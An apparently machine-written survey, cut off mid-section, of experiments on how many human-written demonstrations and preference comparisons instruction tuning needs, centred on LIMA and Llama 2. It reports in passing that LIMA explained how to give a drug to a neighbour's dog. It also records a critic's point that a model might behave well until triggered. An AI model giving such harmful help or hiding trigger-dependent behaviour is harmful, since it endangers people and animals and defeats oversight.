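# How Much Human-Written Data Instruction Tuning and Alignment Need

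## Measuring what human-written examples add

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of language and fact, but it is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Making it answer takes further training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups all such training under the name post-training. People have supplied much of the material for post-training by writing questions and answers, picking the better of two answers, or drawing up rules of conduct. This work is slow and expensive, and researchers have tried to find out by experiment how much of it a model needs.

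### From base model to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-stage procedure that many later experiments modify. The OpenAI team started from the base model GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors, and called the resulting model InstructGPT.

The first stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. A contractor writes a good response to an instruction, and the pair is one demonstration. The model then trains on the demonstrations much as it trained on web text, by predicting each next word, though it is usually scored only on the words of the response. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

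In the second stage, contractors mostly ranked responses instead of writing them. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. A ranking of nine contains 36 preference comparisons, each a judgement that one response is better than another. OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. For each pair, training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred response, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other. In the last stage, the assistant answered about 31,000 more prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning shifted the assistant towards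 high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the instruction-tuned model. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Some newer recipes leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for instance, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. Others leave out the human judge where possible. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes using objective checks to set rewards wherever a task allows, and a learned reward model for the remaining prompts.

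### The parts a person can supply

Creating training data involves writing instructions, writing responses, judging which response is better, and sometimes selecting which examples to include. People need not do all of this themselves. When a model writes most of the data, people may contribute only the seed examples from which it generates the rest, or a written principle that it applies when it judges or revises answers.

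In practice, a dataset can include some of these human contributions without the others. OpenAI's customers wrote most of InstructGPT's instructions, but contractors had to write the earliest ones because few customers sent instructions to a raw base model. LIMA was tuned on 1,000 hand-picked examples, some with answers taken from community websites, so selection was a large part of the human work. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) reversed the usual division of labour. They took passages that people had written for the web, had a model write the instruction that each passage would answer, then had a model grade the resulting pairs and kept only the best. People had written nearly all the responses in the final training set of about 45,000 examples, but only the 3,200 seed examples were written by people as demonstrations.

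"Human data" in a paper may mean any of these parts. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean preference comparisons, and even these come from different kinds of sources. One dataset derives from existing Reddit activity, while others were commissioned from annotators. Applying a result about one part to another therefore requires a separate argument.

### Varying one dose

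A dose-response study trains the same base model several times, changing the amount of one input while keeping the rest fixed, and plots performance against that amount. The dose may be a number of examples, tasks, seeds, comparisons or principles. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) includes a clean study of this kind, though its examples are synthetic. It used the same training recipe on sets of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 9,625 examples from one pool, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. The score rose from 13.7 for the untrained model to 20.2 at 1,000 examples and 22.8 at the full pool, without leveling off in that range. Because results can depend on which examples are drawn, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, averaged three runs on different random subsets at every point.

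It is hard to change the number of examples while keeping the rest of training fixed, because the number of updates to a model depends on the number of examples multiplied by the number of passes over them. A researcher who doubles the examples must either double the updates or halve the passes. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much this matters for demonstrations of long reasoning. With updates held equal, 128 passes over 400 examples beat a single pass over 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on tests of mathematics and science. Scores in those runs fell as the number of examples rose, although the extra examples were no worse than the first ones. Part of the gap arose because models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 passes, and unfinished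 answers score nothing.

Repeating training data does not always help. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, worked at Baseten, a vendor in this market, with training data for four customers' tasks. Past about two passes through the data, they found overfitting, no gain in judged quality, and some loss of general instruction-following. The number of training steps can therefore distort results in either direction, and no standard correction removes the distortion.

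Examples also vary in length. O'Neill and colleagues gave every model in their main sweep 5,000 examples, but the amount of response text per example differed by a factor of 18 to 23 between datasets. The choice of dataset explained 56–87% of the variance in final loss, while learning rate and batch size each explained 7% or less.

Response length also affects judgements of quality. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared four candidate measures of an example's usefulness at a fixed training budget, and the most robust predictor was the ratio of response length to prompt length. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) selected the 1,000 longest examples from a set of 70,000. Two judge models preferred a model tuned on these examples to models tuned on the full set, on the 1,000 examples that another model scored highest for quality, and on LIMA's 1,000 examples.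 The preferred model also wrote the longest answers. If an experiment varies "quality" without matching length, its results may therefore reflect differences in length.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports a diversity score of 89.15 for human-written data and 79.60 for synthetic data, with vocabulary growing much faster in the human text, so comparing equal numbers of human and synthetic examples partly measures the effect of variety. Quality also falls when researchers enlarge a dataset by accepting worse examples. Li, Yu and colleagues saw no improvement from adding more of their web pairs without grading them, but steady improvement from adding more of the pairs that graded well.

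Human and synthetic data can be compared at equal numbers of examples or at equal cost. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) plots its results both ways. Banerjee and colleagues matched the two by cost, estimating $1.30 for a human comparison on helpfulness and about one cent for a synthetic one. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones, and human data never outperformed synthetic data at equal cost. This result is useful for deciding which data to buy, but it does not show that a single human comparison improves the model less than a synthetic one.

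### Two curves, and what a doubling adds

Two formulas recur in this literature. Li, Yu and colleagues fitted their results with a logarithmic curve,

w = a log N + C,

where w is the win rate (the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to that of a fixed reference model), N the number of examples, C a constant that sets the height of the curve, and a the steepness. They found a = 4.43 for Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations, 2.86 for LIMA's data, and 0.22 for FLAN v2, a collection built from standard language-processing tasks. If their logarithm is the natural one, a doubling of the data adds about 3 points for Open Assistant, 2 for LIMA and a sixth of a point for FLAN v2.

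Zhang and colleagues used a power law with a floor,

L = C N^(−b) + E.

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out responses. The exponent b sets how fast extra data reduces the loss. E is the floor, the loss that remains however many examples of that kind the developer adds, and it depends on the model and the task. Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to translation and summarisation, with up to 20 million examples, and their data are quite different from a chat assistant's.

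The table shows an example of a logarithmic curve and of a power law, both with invented numbers. The logarithmic curve is w = 10 log₁₀ N + 20, with w in percentage points. The power law has C = 5, b = 1/3 and E = 1.

| Invented curve | 1,000 examples | 2,000 | Gain | 100,000 examples | 200,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (win rate, %) | 50 | 53 | 3 | 70 | 73 | 3 |
| Power law with floor (loss) | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.02 |

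On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of the data adds 3 points, so the curve never levels off, but later doublings take more new examples. The first doubling in the table takes 1,000 and the other takes 100,000. The win rate is 50% with 1,000 examples, 60% with 10,000 and 70% with 100,000, so each further 10 points takes ten times as much data. The formula can only describe part of the real curve, since it gives a win rate of 110% at a billion examples.

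With a floor, each doubling of the number of examples removes a constant share of the remaining distance to it, about a fifth in the invented case. Doubling 100,000 examples therefore gains less than a quarter as much as doubling 1,000, and the gain eventually becomes too small for any test to detect.

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, applied the power law to instruction tuning, with N in tokens (word pieces) and an extra term for help from other subjects. Their exponents for general instructions, mathematics and code lay between 0.043 and 0.051, and their floors between 1.10 and 1.49. With such small exponents, doubling the data removes only about 3% of the remaining distance to the floor, and over the ninefold range of data they tried, the curve is almost indistinguishable from a logarithmic one. They also estimated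 five parameters per subject from only five data sizes, so each floor is an extrapolation and does not establish where more human effort stops helping.

Some curves follow neither formula. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human comparisons of summaries, its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% at 230 examples, returned to its starting level at about 6,000, and reached 53% at 12,000. A study that stopped at 300 examples would have found the human data harmful. They tentatively suggest that a small training set damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Two other models, which could hardly summarise before training, showed no dip.

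### The measuring instruments

Each of these curves plots measurements, and human ratings are the most direct kind. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to score responses from 1 to 7, and also computed win rates against an instruction-tuned model. They chose that model because it performed near the middle of the group, which left room for scores to move up or down. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a good deal of any rating reflects the rater's taste.

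A model can do the judging far more cheaply than people can. Banerjee and colleagues checked their model judge against two people, both authors of the paper. On helpfulness, the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. These results are somewhat reassuring, but each figure is based on 50 comparisons and has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points.

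Judge models have known biases, and the best documented is a preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval is a widely used test in which a model compares answers with those of a reference system. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that changing the prompt, without any training, raised GPT-4's win rate there from 50% to 70%. The paper splits a win rate into the desirability of an answer and the amount of information in it, and longer answers tend to gain on the second. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length with a statistical model that estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. The corrected scores track human preferences better, but they still depend on length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested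 length changed. That six-point difference is twice the gain from doubling the data on the invented logarithmic curve.

Objective benchmarks, whose questions have checkable answers, don't depend on taste, but they require a model to give its answer in the expected form. *Revisiting Instruction Fine-tuned Model Evaluation to Guide Industrial Applications* (2023) describes an experiment with exact-match scoring, where only an identical answer counts. Synthetic examples, even those with random labels, taught the format well enough to raise the score. As the number of samples grew, human data began to raise it more than synthetic data did. The steep early rise in score as human examples are added may therefore come from the model learning how to lay out an answer, which a hundred synthetic examples would also have taught it.

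For preference data, researchers often report reward-model accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model picks the response that the person picked. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.4% for contractors whose judgements were in the training data and 69.6% for contractors whose judgements were not. The reward model probably still has room to improve, even though 72.4% is close to the 72.6% rate at which contractors agreed with each other. If two contractors judge independently and agree 72.6% of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority view would match a single contractor between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure would be 73% only if about 55% of all pairs were pure toss-ups and contractors never disagreed on the rest, and it would be 84% if contractors were equally likely to disagree on every pair.

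Loss on held-out text is the cheapest measure, and the power law is usually fitted to it. But it only loosely predicts what users would prefer, so helpfulness may keep improving after the loss levels off. InstructGPT's validation loss began to worsen after one pass over the demonstrations, while human ratings kept improving with more passes. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss was a sensible way to rank models trained with the same recipe, but not models from different families.

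With any of these instruments, scores can level off even when the models are still improving. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and are also near the highest level anyone has observed. If the scores are that close but not near that level, they call it stagnation, which may come from noise or an insensitive test. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 were saturated.

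Their test compares a difference in scores with its standard error, and the same arithmetic applies to a dose-response curve. Suppose the invented logarithmic curve is the truth, and a study scores each model on 200 prompts. Near a win rate of 50%, chance alone gives each score a standard error of 3.5 points and the difference between two scores an error of 5, so only differences of about 10 points pass the usual 95% threshold. Going from 1,000 examples to 8,000 adds 9 points. The study would report that returns had ended at 1,000. With 2,048 prompts, the number Banerjee and colleagues used, the threshold drops to about 3.1 points, still slightly more than one doubling adds. (Scoring both models on the same prompts usually narrows the error somewhat.)

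A reference model that is too weak has a similar effect. Li, Yu and colleagues reported win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, of 95% for GPT-4, 91% for Claude 2 and 89% for ChatGPT. Win rates this high leave little room to measure further improvement.

*SFT-TA* (2025), which concerns models that code interview material into themes, is an example of such a reading. The researchers trained on 100, 200, 300, 600 and 900 examples, saw the win rate climb most between 100 and 300, and concluded that about 300 labelled examples suffice for stable performance. That may be true for their task, but on a logarithmic curve, going from 100 to 300 examples raises the win rate as much as going from 300 to 900. A single win-rate curve with five training-set sizes can hardly show whether the models had stopped learning or the gains had become too small to distinguish from measurement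 error.

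## How many demonstrations are enough: LIMA and Llama 2

Two 2023 papers from Meta gave figures for how many demonstrations a chat assistant needs. In May, *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that about 1,000 could be enough. In July, *Llama 2* reported that tens of thousands had been enough for its models. Only *LIMA* includes experiments that vary the number, and they answer a narrower question than its subtitle suggests.

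Zhou and colleagues wanted to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is true, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. They collected 1,000 examples with varied prompts and a uniform style of answer, then tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on them without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning.

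### The thousand examples

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

Most of the people who wrote these responses were writing for other people on the web, not to train a model. The researchers sampled from 174 sites on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network, taking the highest-scoring questions on each site and the top answer to each question. They dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, they sampled a category, then an article within it, and used the article's title as the prompt. Popular replies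 on Reddit are often jokes, so the researchers picked 150 story premises and stories from the site by hand.

The researchers wrote only the 200 examples in the last row from scratch. They kept to one tone, and many of their answers acknowledge the question before answering it, which seemed to help in early trials. Super-Natural Instructions is a collection of standard language-processing tasks. The researchers took one random example from each of 50 tasks, such as summarising and paraphrasing, and edited some of the examples slightly. In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues count these 50 as manually written too, for a total of 250. By the averages in the table, the 200 original answers make up about a tenth of the response text, and wikiHow articles make up more than half.

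The count of 1,000 examples leaves out a good deal of human work. Stack Exchange voters and wikiHow moderators had already sorted good answers from bad ones. The researchers also wrote 50 more prompts, which they used to pick a version of the model by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data. They couldn't rely on the usual automatic measure because, as training went on, LIMA got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange text while its answers got better. They acknowledge that building such a dataset takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up.

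### LIMA against five assistants

For the main test, the researchers wrote 230 new prompts and took 70 more from Reddit. Each model answered each prompt once. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answer side by side with another model's and marked whether either was significantly better. The other models' answers were from April 2023.

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues report that LIMA's answers were equivalent to GPT-4's or preferred over them in 43% of cases. The forum post *MetaAI*, subtitled "less is less for alignment", criticises this figure for adding ties to wins. The other columns below follow from the separate win and loss rates, which the post also lists.

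| Rival | LIMA better (%) | Neither (%) | Rival better (%) | LIMA's share, ties left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 67 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 56 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 44 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 24 |

The critic's own estimate for LIMA against GPT-4 is slightly higher, at 29%, because it divides ties between the two models. By either measure, LIMA clearly lost to GPT-4 and Claude. Its results against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and against Google's Bard are not statistically significant at the usual 95% level, because a 9-point difference on 300 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points.

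The win over Alpaca 65B is far too large to be due to chance, and it is the most informative of the five results because Alpaca 65B started from the same base model. Zhou and colleagues tuned it on 52,000 examples with answers written by an older OpenAI model, so the two datasets differ in size, authorship and style. The comparison shows that 1,000 well-chosen examples can beat 52,000 mediocre ones, but not what another 51,000 examples of LIMA's quality would have added.

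The researchers also rated 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements, including 25 that were excellent. LIMA did about as well on 20 prompts unlike anything in its training set, where 45% of its answers were excellent and 20% failed, though this sample is small. GPT-4 ranked the models much as the crowd workers did when given the same comparisons. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, it agreed with people 78–79% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (78–82%).

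### Variety, filtering and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one factor and keep the others fixed. They used a smaller LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and the same training settings throughout. Each tuned model wrote five answers to every test prompt, and GPT-3.5 graded each answer for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. The standard training set had 2,000 examples because training was less stable with 1,000, so the paper's figure of 1,000 applies to the large model.

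To test the effect of prompt variety, LIMA compared a model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with one trained on 2,000 wikiHow examples. Both sources have good answers, but every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. LIMA notes that the two sources may differ in other ways. Length is an obvious difference, since the wikiHow responses in LIMA's training set were more than three times as long.

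To test the effect of data quality, LIMA compared the filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 that had not been filtered for quality or style. The model trained on the filtered set scored half a point higher on a six-point scale, which is a large effect. But the filter had also removed every answer under 1,200 characters, so some of the gain may come from length. Several studies in the previous section found that judges rate longer answers higher.

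To test the effect of quantity, LIMA trained models on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the smallest. The grades did not improve. This experiment is the basis for the idea that alignment needs few examples, but it has four weaknesses as evidence.

The added examples all came from Stack Exchange, where answers are explanatory, single-turn and fairly uniform in style. A model trained on 2,000 of them has probably learned that style. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that adding examples brings diminishing returns if the variety of prompts doesn't grow to match.

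The added examples may also have been slightly worse. The sampling procedure took the highest-scoring questions on each site, so a sample 16 times as large would have had to include questions much further down the list. The filter set only a minimum standard, so average quality could still have fallen.

LIMA explains its best-known result, which came from a 65-billion-parameter model, with a quantity experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not repeat that experiment on the larger model, which may gain more or less from additional examples.

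The last weakness is that, at the top of the grading scale, the grade depends on layout, which a model can learn from few examples. GPT-3.5 was instructed to give a 5 to an answer that was complete and insightful but poorly organised, and a 6 only if the answer also used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The grades were therefore poorly suited to detecting any gains in accuracy or thoroughness from the larger samples.

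The quantity experiment therefore suggests only that a small model trained on a few thousand good answers of one kind gains little visible helpfulness from more of the same kind. Li, Yu and colleagues did find a gain from adding examples within LIMA's own, more varied dataset, but their fitted curve can't extend beyond the 1,000 examples in that dataset.

### Thirty dialogues, six layouts and thirteen refusals

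Adding a few examples of a new kind had a much larger effect. LIMA's training set contained only single questions with single answers, no conversations. When the researchers held ten live conversations with the model, in six of them it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. They then wrote ten dialogues, edited another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained a new model from the base model on the original 1,000 examples plus these 30.

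Adding the dialogues raised the share of excellent turns from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The new model was significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three. Turns within a conversation depend on one another, so counting by conversation is safer, and seven wins with no losses would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The researchers did not try 300 dialogues, so we can't tell from this experiment at what point adding more would stop helping.

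Zhou and colleagues took this jump as evidence that the base model could already converse and that 30 examples were enough to bring out the ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (February 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It describes a program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, that raised a 32-billion-parameter base model to 72.2% on a test of school mathematics.

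LIMA learned to follow instructions about layout from six examples. In early trials, the model could not reliably structure an answer as requested, such as by writing a summary in bullet points. The researchers added six examples of this kind to the training data, including a product page with three named sections and a set of questions and answers based on an article. Afterwards, the model could write a marketing plan under the headings a user asked for, although the training data contained none. The researchers describe the improvement as great, but the evidence is thin, since they show only two prompts and report no score.

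LIMA's training data includes 13 prompts with some degree of toxicity or malice, to which the researchers wrote full or partial refusals with an explanation. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80%, including six of the ten in which the user had malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was only implied. For example, when asked for something to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it named a drug and explained how to give it. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of safe responses could lie anywhere between about 63% and 90%. Without a model trained on only the other 987 examples, we also can't tell how much the 13 refusals contributed to that rate.

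The forum critic also objects that the researchers wrote most of the test prompts themselves, since people are poor judges of how hard their own attacks are, and that they never gave the same prompts to GPT-4, Claude or Bard, which would have taken a few hours. The critic further argues that no small set of good examples can make a model safe, because the same examples are consistent with a character that behaves well until something triggers it. One reply was that ruling out every bad answer was never part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The critic conceded that Zhou and colleagues had not defined how good a "sufficiently" tuned model must be, and much of the disagreement depends on what that word means. A model that answers safely four times in five may be a fair demonstration of how little data it takes to change behaviour, but it is not fit for public use.

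### A replication that depended on the test

The critic complained mainly that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, but some forum commenters didn't think they needed to. One thought human judgement was better than most benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into the training data. Another pointed out that standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, measure abilities that alignment training hardly changes.

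Jha, Havens and colleagues ran both kinds of test in *LIMIT* (November 2023). They tuned two open base models from MosaicML, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, separately on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on a much larger set, which had 59,300 examples for the 7B model and 56,200 for the 30B model. MosaicML had designed both larger sets with standard benchmarks in mind, and they contain mostly short answers. The researchers then scored every model on 34 benchmarks and had GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

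The two tests gave conflicting results. On the benchmarks, the LIMA-tuned models beat their base models but fell behind the models tuned on the larger sets, especially in reading comprehension. GPT-4, however, preferred the LIMA-tuned models. At 30B, it chose LIMA's answers over those of the full-set model 60.7% of the time, and it still tended to prefer them when the prompts came from the other dataset. Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA-tuned models wrote longer answers with more bullet points. They did not measure length, and they acknowledge that GPT-4 may simply prefer longer answers.

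They also tested whether size explained the benchmark gap. For the 7B model, a random 5,000 of the 59,300 examples gave the same benchmark scores as the full set. For the 30B model, a random 1,000 of the 56,200 was enough. They concluded that performance depends on a dataset's make-up, not its size. Unlike LIMA's quantity experiment, this one held the mix of sources constant while the amount changed, which makes it a better test.

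Their results with GPT-4 as judge complicate that conclusion. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won against the LIMA-tuned model of the same size.

| Base model | Tuned on the random subset | Tuned on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 40.9% (5,000 examples) | 45.3% (59,300 examples) |
| MPT-30B | 20.5% (1,000 examples) | 39.3% (56,200 examples) |

At 7B the difference could easily be chance. At 30B, the model trained on the full set won nearly twice as often against the same opponent as the model trained on the subset, a gap about five times its standard error. The extra 55,200 examples apparently improved open-ended answers considerably but not multiple-choice scores. Jha and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so random variation in training could account for part of the gap. Still, alignment training hardly changes scores on these multiple-choice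 benchmarks, so the lack of improvement there is weak evidence that more demonstrations are useless.

Mixing the datasets worked well on both tests. The 7B model tuned on LIMA's examples plus the 5,000 came close to the one tuned on the full set on benchmarks, and GPT-4 preferred it to the LIMA-tuned model 65.1% of the time. The 30B model tuned on LIMA's examples plus the 1,000 also came close to its full-set counterpart on benchmarks, and won 46.7% of its comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model. A few thousand examples were enough for decent results on two quite different tests, if they included both kinds of material.

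*RAISE* (April 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on small selections from a better dataset, the open instruction-tuning collection Tülu 3. When algorithms chose the best 1% of the examples, no model beat one trained on the full dataset. With 5%, two of the selection methods did slightly better than the full dataset. The paper's explanation is that "less is more" appears mostly when the full dataset contains many poor examples, and weakens when nearly every example is useful. Tülu 3 has about 930,000 examples, according to *DynamixSFT* (2025). If the experiment drew on all of them, 1% is about 9,000, nine times the size of LIMA's training set.

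### Why Meta stopped at 27,540

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) began with public instruction-tuning collections, which contain millions of examples, but found many of them too uniform and too low in quality for training a conversational assistant. They then paid vendors whose annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers. When they set aside the public examples and trained on several thousand from the vendors, their results "notably improved".

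The Llama 2 team found that annotations "in the order of tens of thousands" were enough for a high-quality result, and stopped collecting them at 27,540.

The Llama 2 report does not measure the point at which more demonstrations stop helping, though readers often take it that way. Touvron and colleagues give no scores for models trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 27,540 demonstrations, and they do not name the test they used to judge that results had improved or were good enough. Like LIMA's win over Alpaca, their comparison of several thousand examples with several million does not isolate the effect of quantity, because the two sets also differed in source, style and suitability for dialogue.

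For Meta, "enough" demonstrations meant enough to give reinforcement learning a starting point, and that later stage would provide much of the remaining improvement. Meta collected about 1.4 million preference comparisons for it, roughly 50 for every demonstration, and the reward models' accuracy was still rising when the report came out. A developer who planned to stop after instruction tuning might have bought more demonstrations.

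Touvron and colleagues compared the annotators' answers for 180 examples with answers sampled from the tuned model. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive with the human ones. They inferred that annotators' time would be better spent comparing answers than writing them, and shifted their spending accordingly.

The inference is sensible, because a model that learns by imitation has little to gain from demonstrations no better than what it already writes. But 180 examples is a small sample, and the report does not say how often the model's answers were competitive with the annotators', who judged them, or whether the judges knew which answers were the model's. The check also showed only that the model had caught up with these annotators on these prompts, and better writers or harder prompts might have given a different result.

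The Llama 2 report suggests that the writers mattered. Touvron and colleagues found that data from different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance", but they do not name the vendors or give the size of the differences. If the same number of demonstrations from two suppliers can produce noticeably different models, then the figure of 27,540 depends as much on Meta's suppliers in 2023 as on Llama 2, and another developer can't use it to determine how many demonstrations it needs.

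Touvron and colleagues describe their experience as similar in spirit to LIMA's. Both teams preferred a small clean dataset to a large messy one, but the Llama 2 team knew of LIMA's result and still bought more than 27 times as many demonstrations. A year earlier, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, which is between the two amounts.

### What developers reported from 2024 to 2026

By the time Meta published its next report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, in July 2024, most of its fine-tuning data came from models. Annotators still supplied prompts, but for many of these an earlier version of Llama 3 wrote between 10 and 30 candidate answers, and a reward model trained on human comparisons picked the best one. This method, called rejection sampling, produces demonstrations without a person writing them. The report lists two other main sources, synthetic data for particular skills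 and "small amounts of human-curated data".

It breaks the data down by subject, not by whether a person or a model wrote it, but some sections give an idea of scale. Human annotations from linguists and native speakers made up 2.4% of the multilingual examples. For programming, the team generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples. For very long documents, the team relied mainly on earlier versions of Llama 3, because they judged it largely impractical to ask people to do such tedious reading.

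People still wrote some of the data. After choosing the better of two answers, annotators could edit it, so some of the comparison data included human edits. Teaching the model to use tools such as a search engine relied heavily on people, who picked or corrected the model's messages one at a time. Rejection sampling brought no gain there. Meta also asked people for new questions in areas of mathematics where the model was weak.

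The programming work also shows a limit to replacing human answers with a model's own. Training the largest Llama 3 on its own code did not help and sometimes made it worse. It improved once the team ran the generated programs, returned the errors to the model, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. Human demonstrations had supplied information from outside the model, and without them that information had to come from another source, in this case from running the code.

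Reports from 2025 describe human writing as one part of a much larger dataset. *Every FLOP Counts* (March 2025), on the Ling models, describes an initial set of one to two million examples drawn from human annotations and open-source material, which models then expanded. *Grove MoE* (August 2025) gives the same number in very similar words, so the two accounts may not be independent. Neither separates the human annotations from the open-source material. Both explain that synthetic data was used because human data is scarce and expensive. This doesn't show that the gains from human data had levelled off, because a developer may stop buying data that still helps if a substitute is much cheaper.

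Open collections are easier to break down by source. Tülu 2, from 2023, had about 320,000 examples, including all 1,000 of LIMA's, which made up 0.3% of the total. *DynamixSFT* lists 9,000 examples from No Robots, 7,000 from OpenAssistant and 100,000 from Aya among the 930,000 in Tülu 3. These three collections are known for human-written answers, and together they make up about 12% of Tülu 3. Most of that share comes from Aya, which is multilingual. The largest single source in Tülu 3 is a set of 149,000 synthetic mathematics problems.

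Developers now replace even model answers that people once chose with answers from newer models. For the instruction-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model, the developers took prompts from several sources, including logs of real conversations. *Olmo 3* (December 2025) describes how they kept the prompts but replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1.

The most recent recipes use millions of demonstrations. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes how a team at Amazon tuned an open base model of 106 billion parameters on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. The team commissioned no new human annotation, and many of the datasets contain answers by models such as DeepSeek-R1. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (October 2026) reports a mix of about 5.27 million examples. Models from two other developers supplied the mathematics and programming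 answers and corrected mistakes that Turing's own model had made.

The number of demonstrations has grown several hundredfold since Llama 2, while developers have commissioned fewer of them from people. These recipes don't show how much a further 10,000 human-written examples would add. They do show that developers want far more than 1,000 demonstrations when they can get them almost for free, which is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of LIMA.

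The mixes have grown partly because they cover more than general conversation, the behaviour that LIMA's examples mainly taught. Conversation accounts for 17.7% of Amazon's examples and 12.2% of the text the model learned to produce. The rest is science, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Chang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning builds capability as well as preparing a model for reinforcement learning. After instruction tuning alone, their model scored 90.8% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, and 90.0% on the 2026 edition. The finished assistant released by the base model's developer scored 84.2% and 86.5%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Chang and colleagues' model scored lower than the assistant, at 68.2% against 73.9%. They caution that some of their conclusions come from experience in training and not from controlled comparisons.

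## Skills that stop improving and skills that keep improving

LIMA's quantity test measured only how helpful a model's answers looked, but most examples in recent large tuning recipes are about mathematics, programming and science. Those examples are useful only if tuning can improve those skills. Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis suggests that it mostly can't, because a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training".

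If this is right, performance should rise steeply over the first examples, as the model learns the format, and then flatten at a level set by pretraining.

### Format, ability and knowledge

A base model that scores badly on school mathematics may be answering in the wrong form, for instance by writing a second problem instead of solving the one it was given. It may have a method that works but use it only some of the time. Or it may lack a method or a fact that the problems require.

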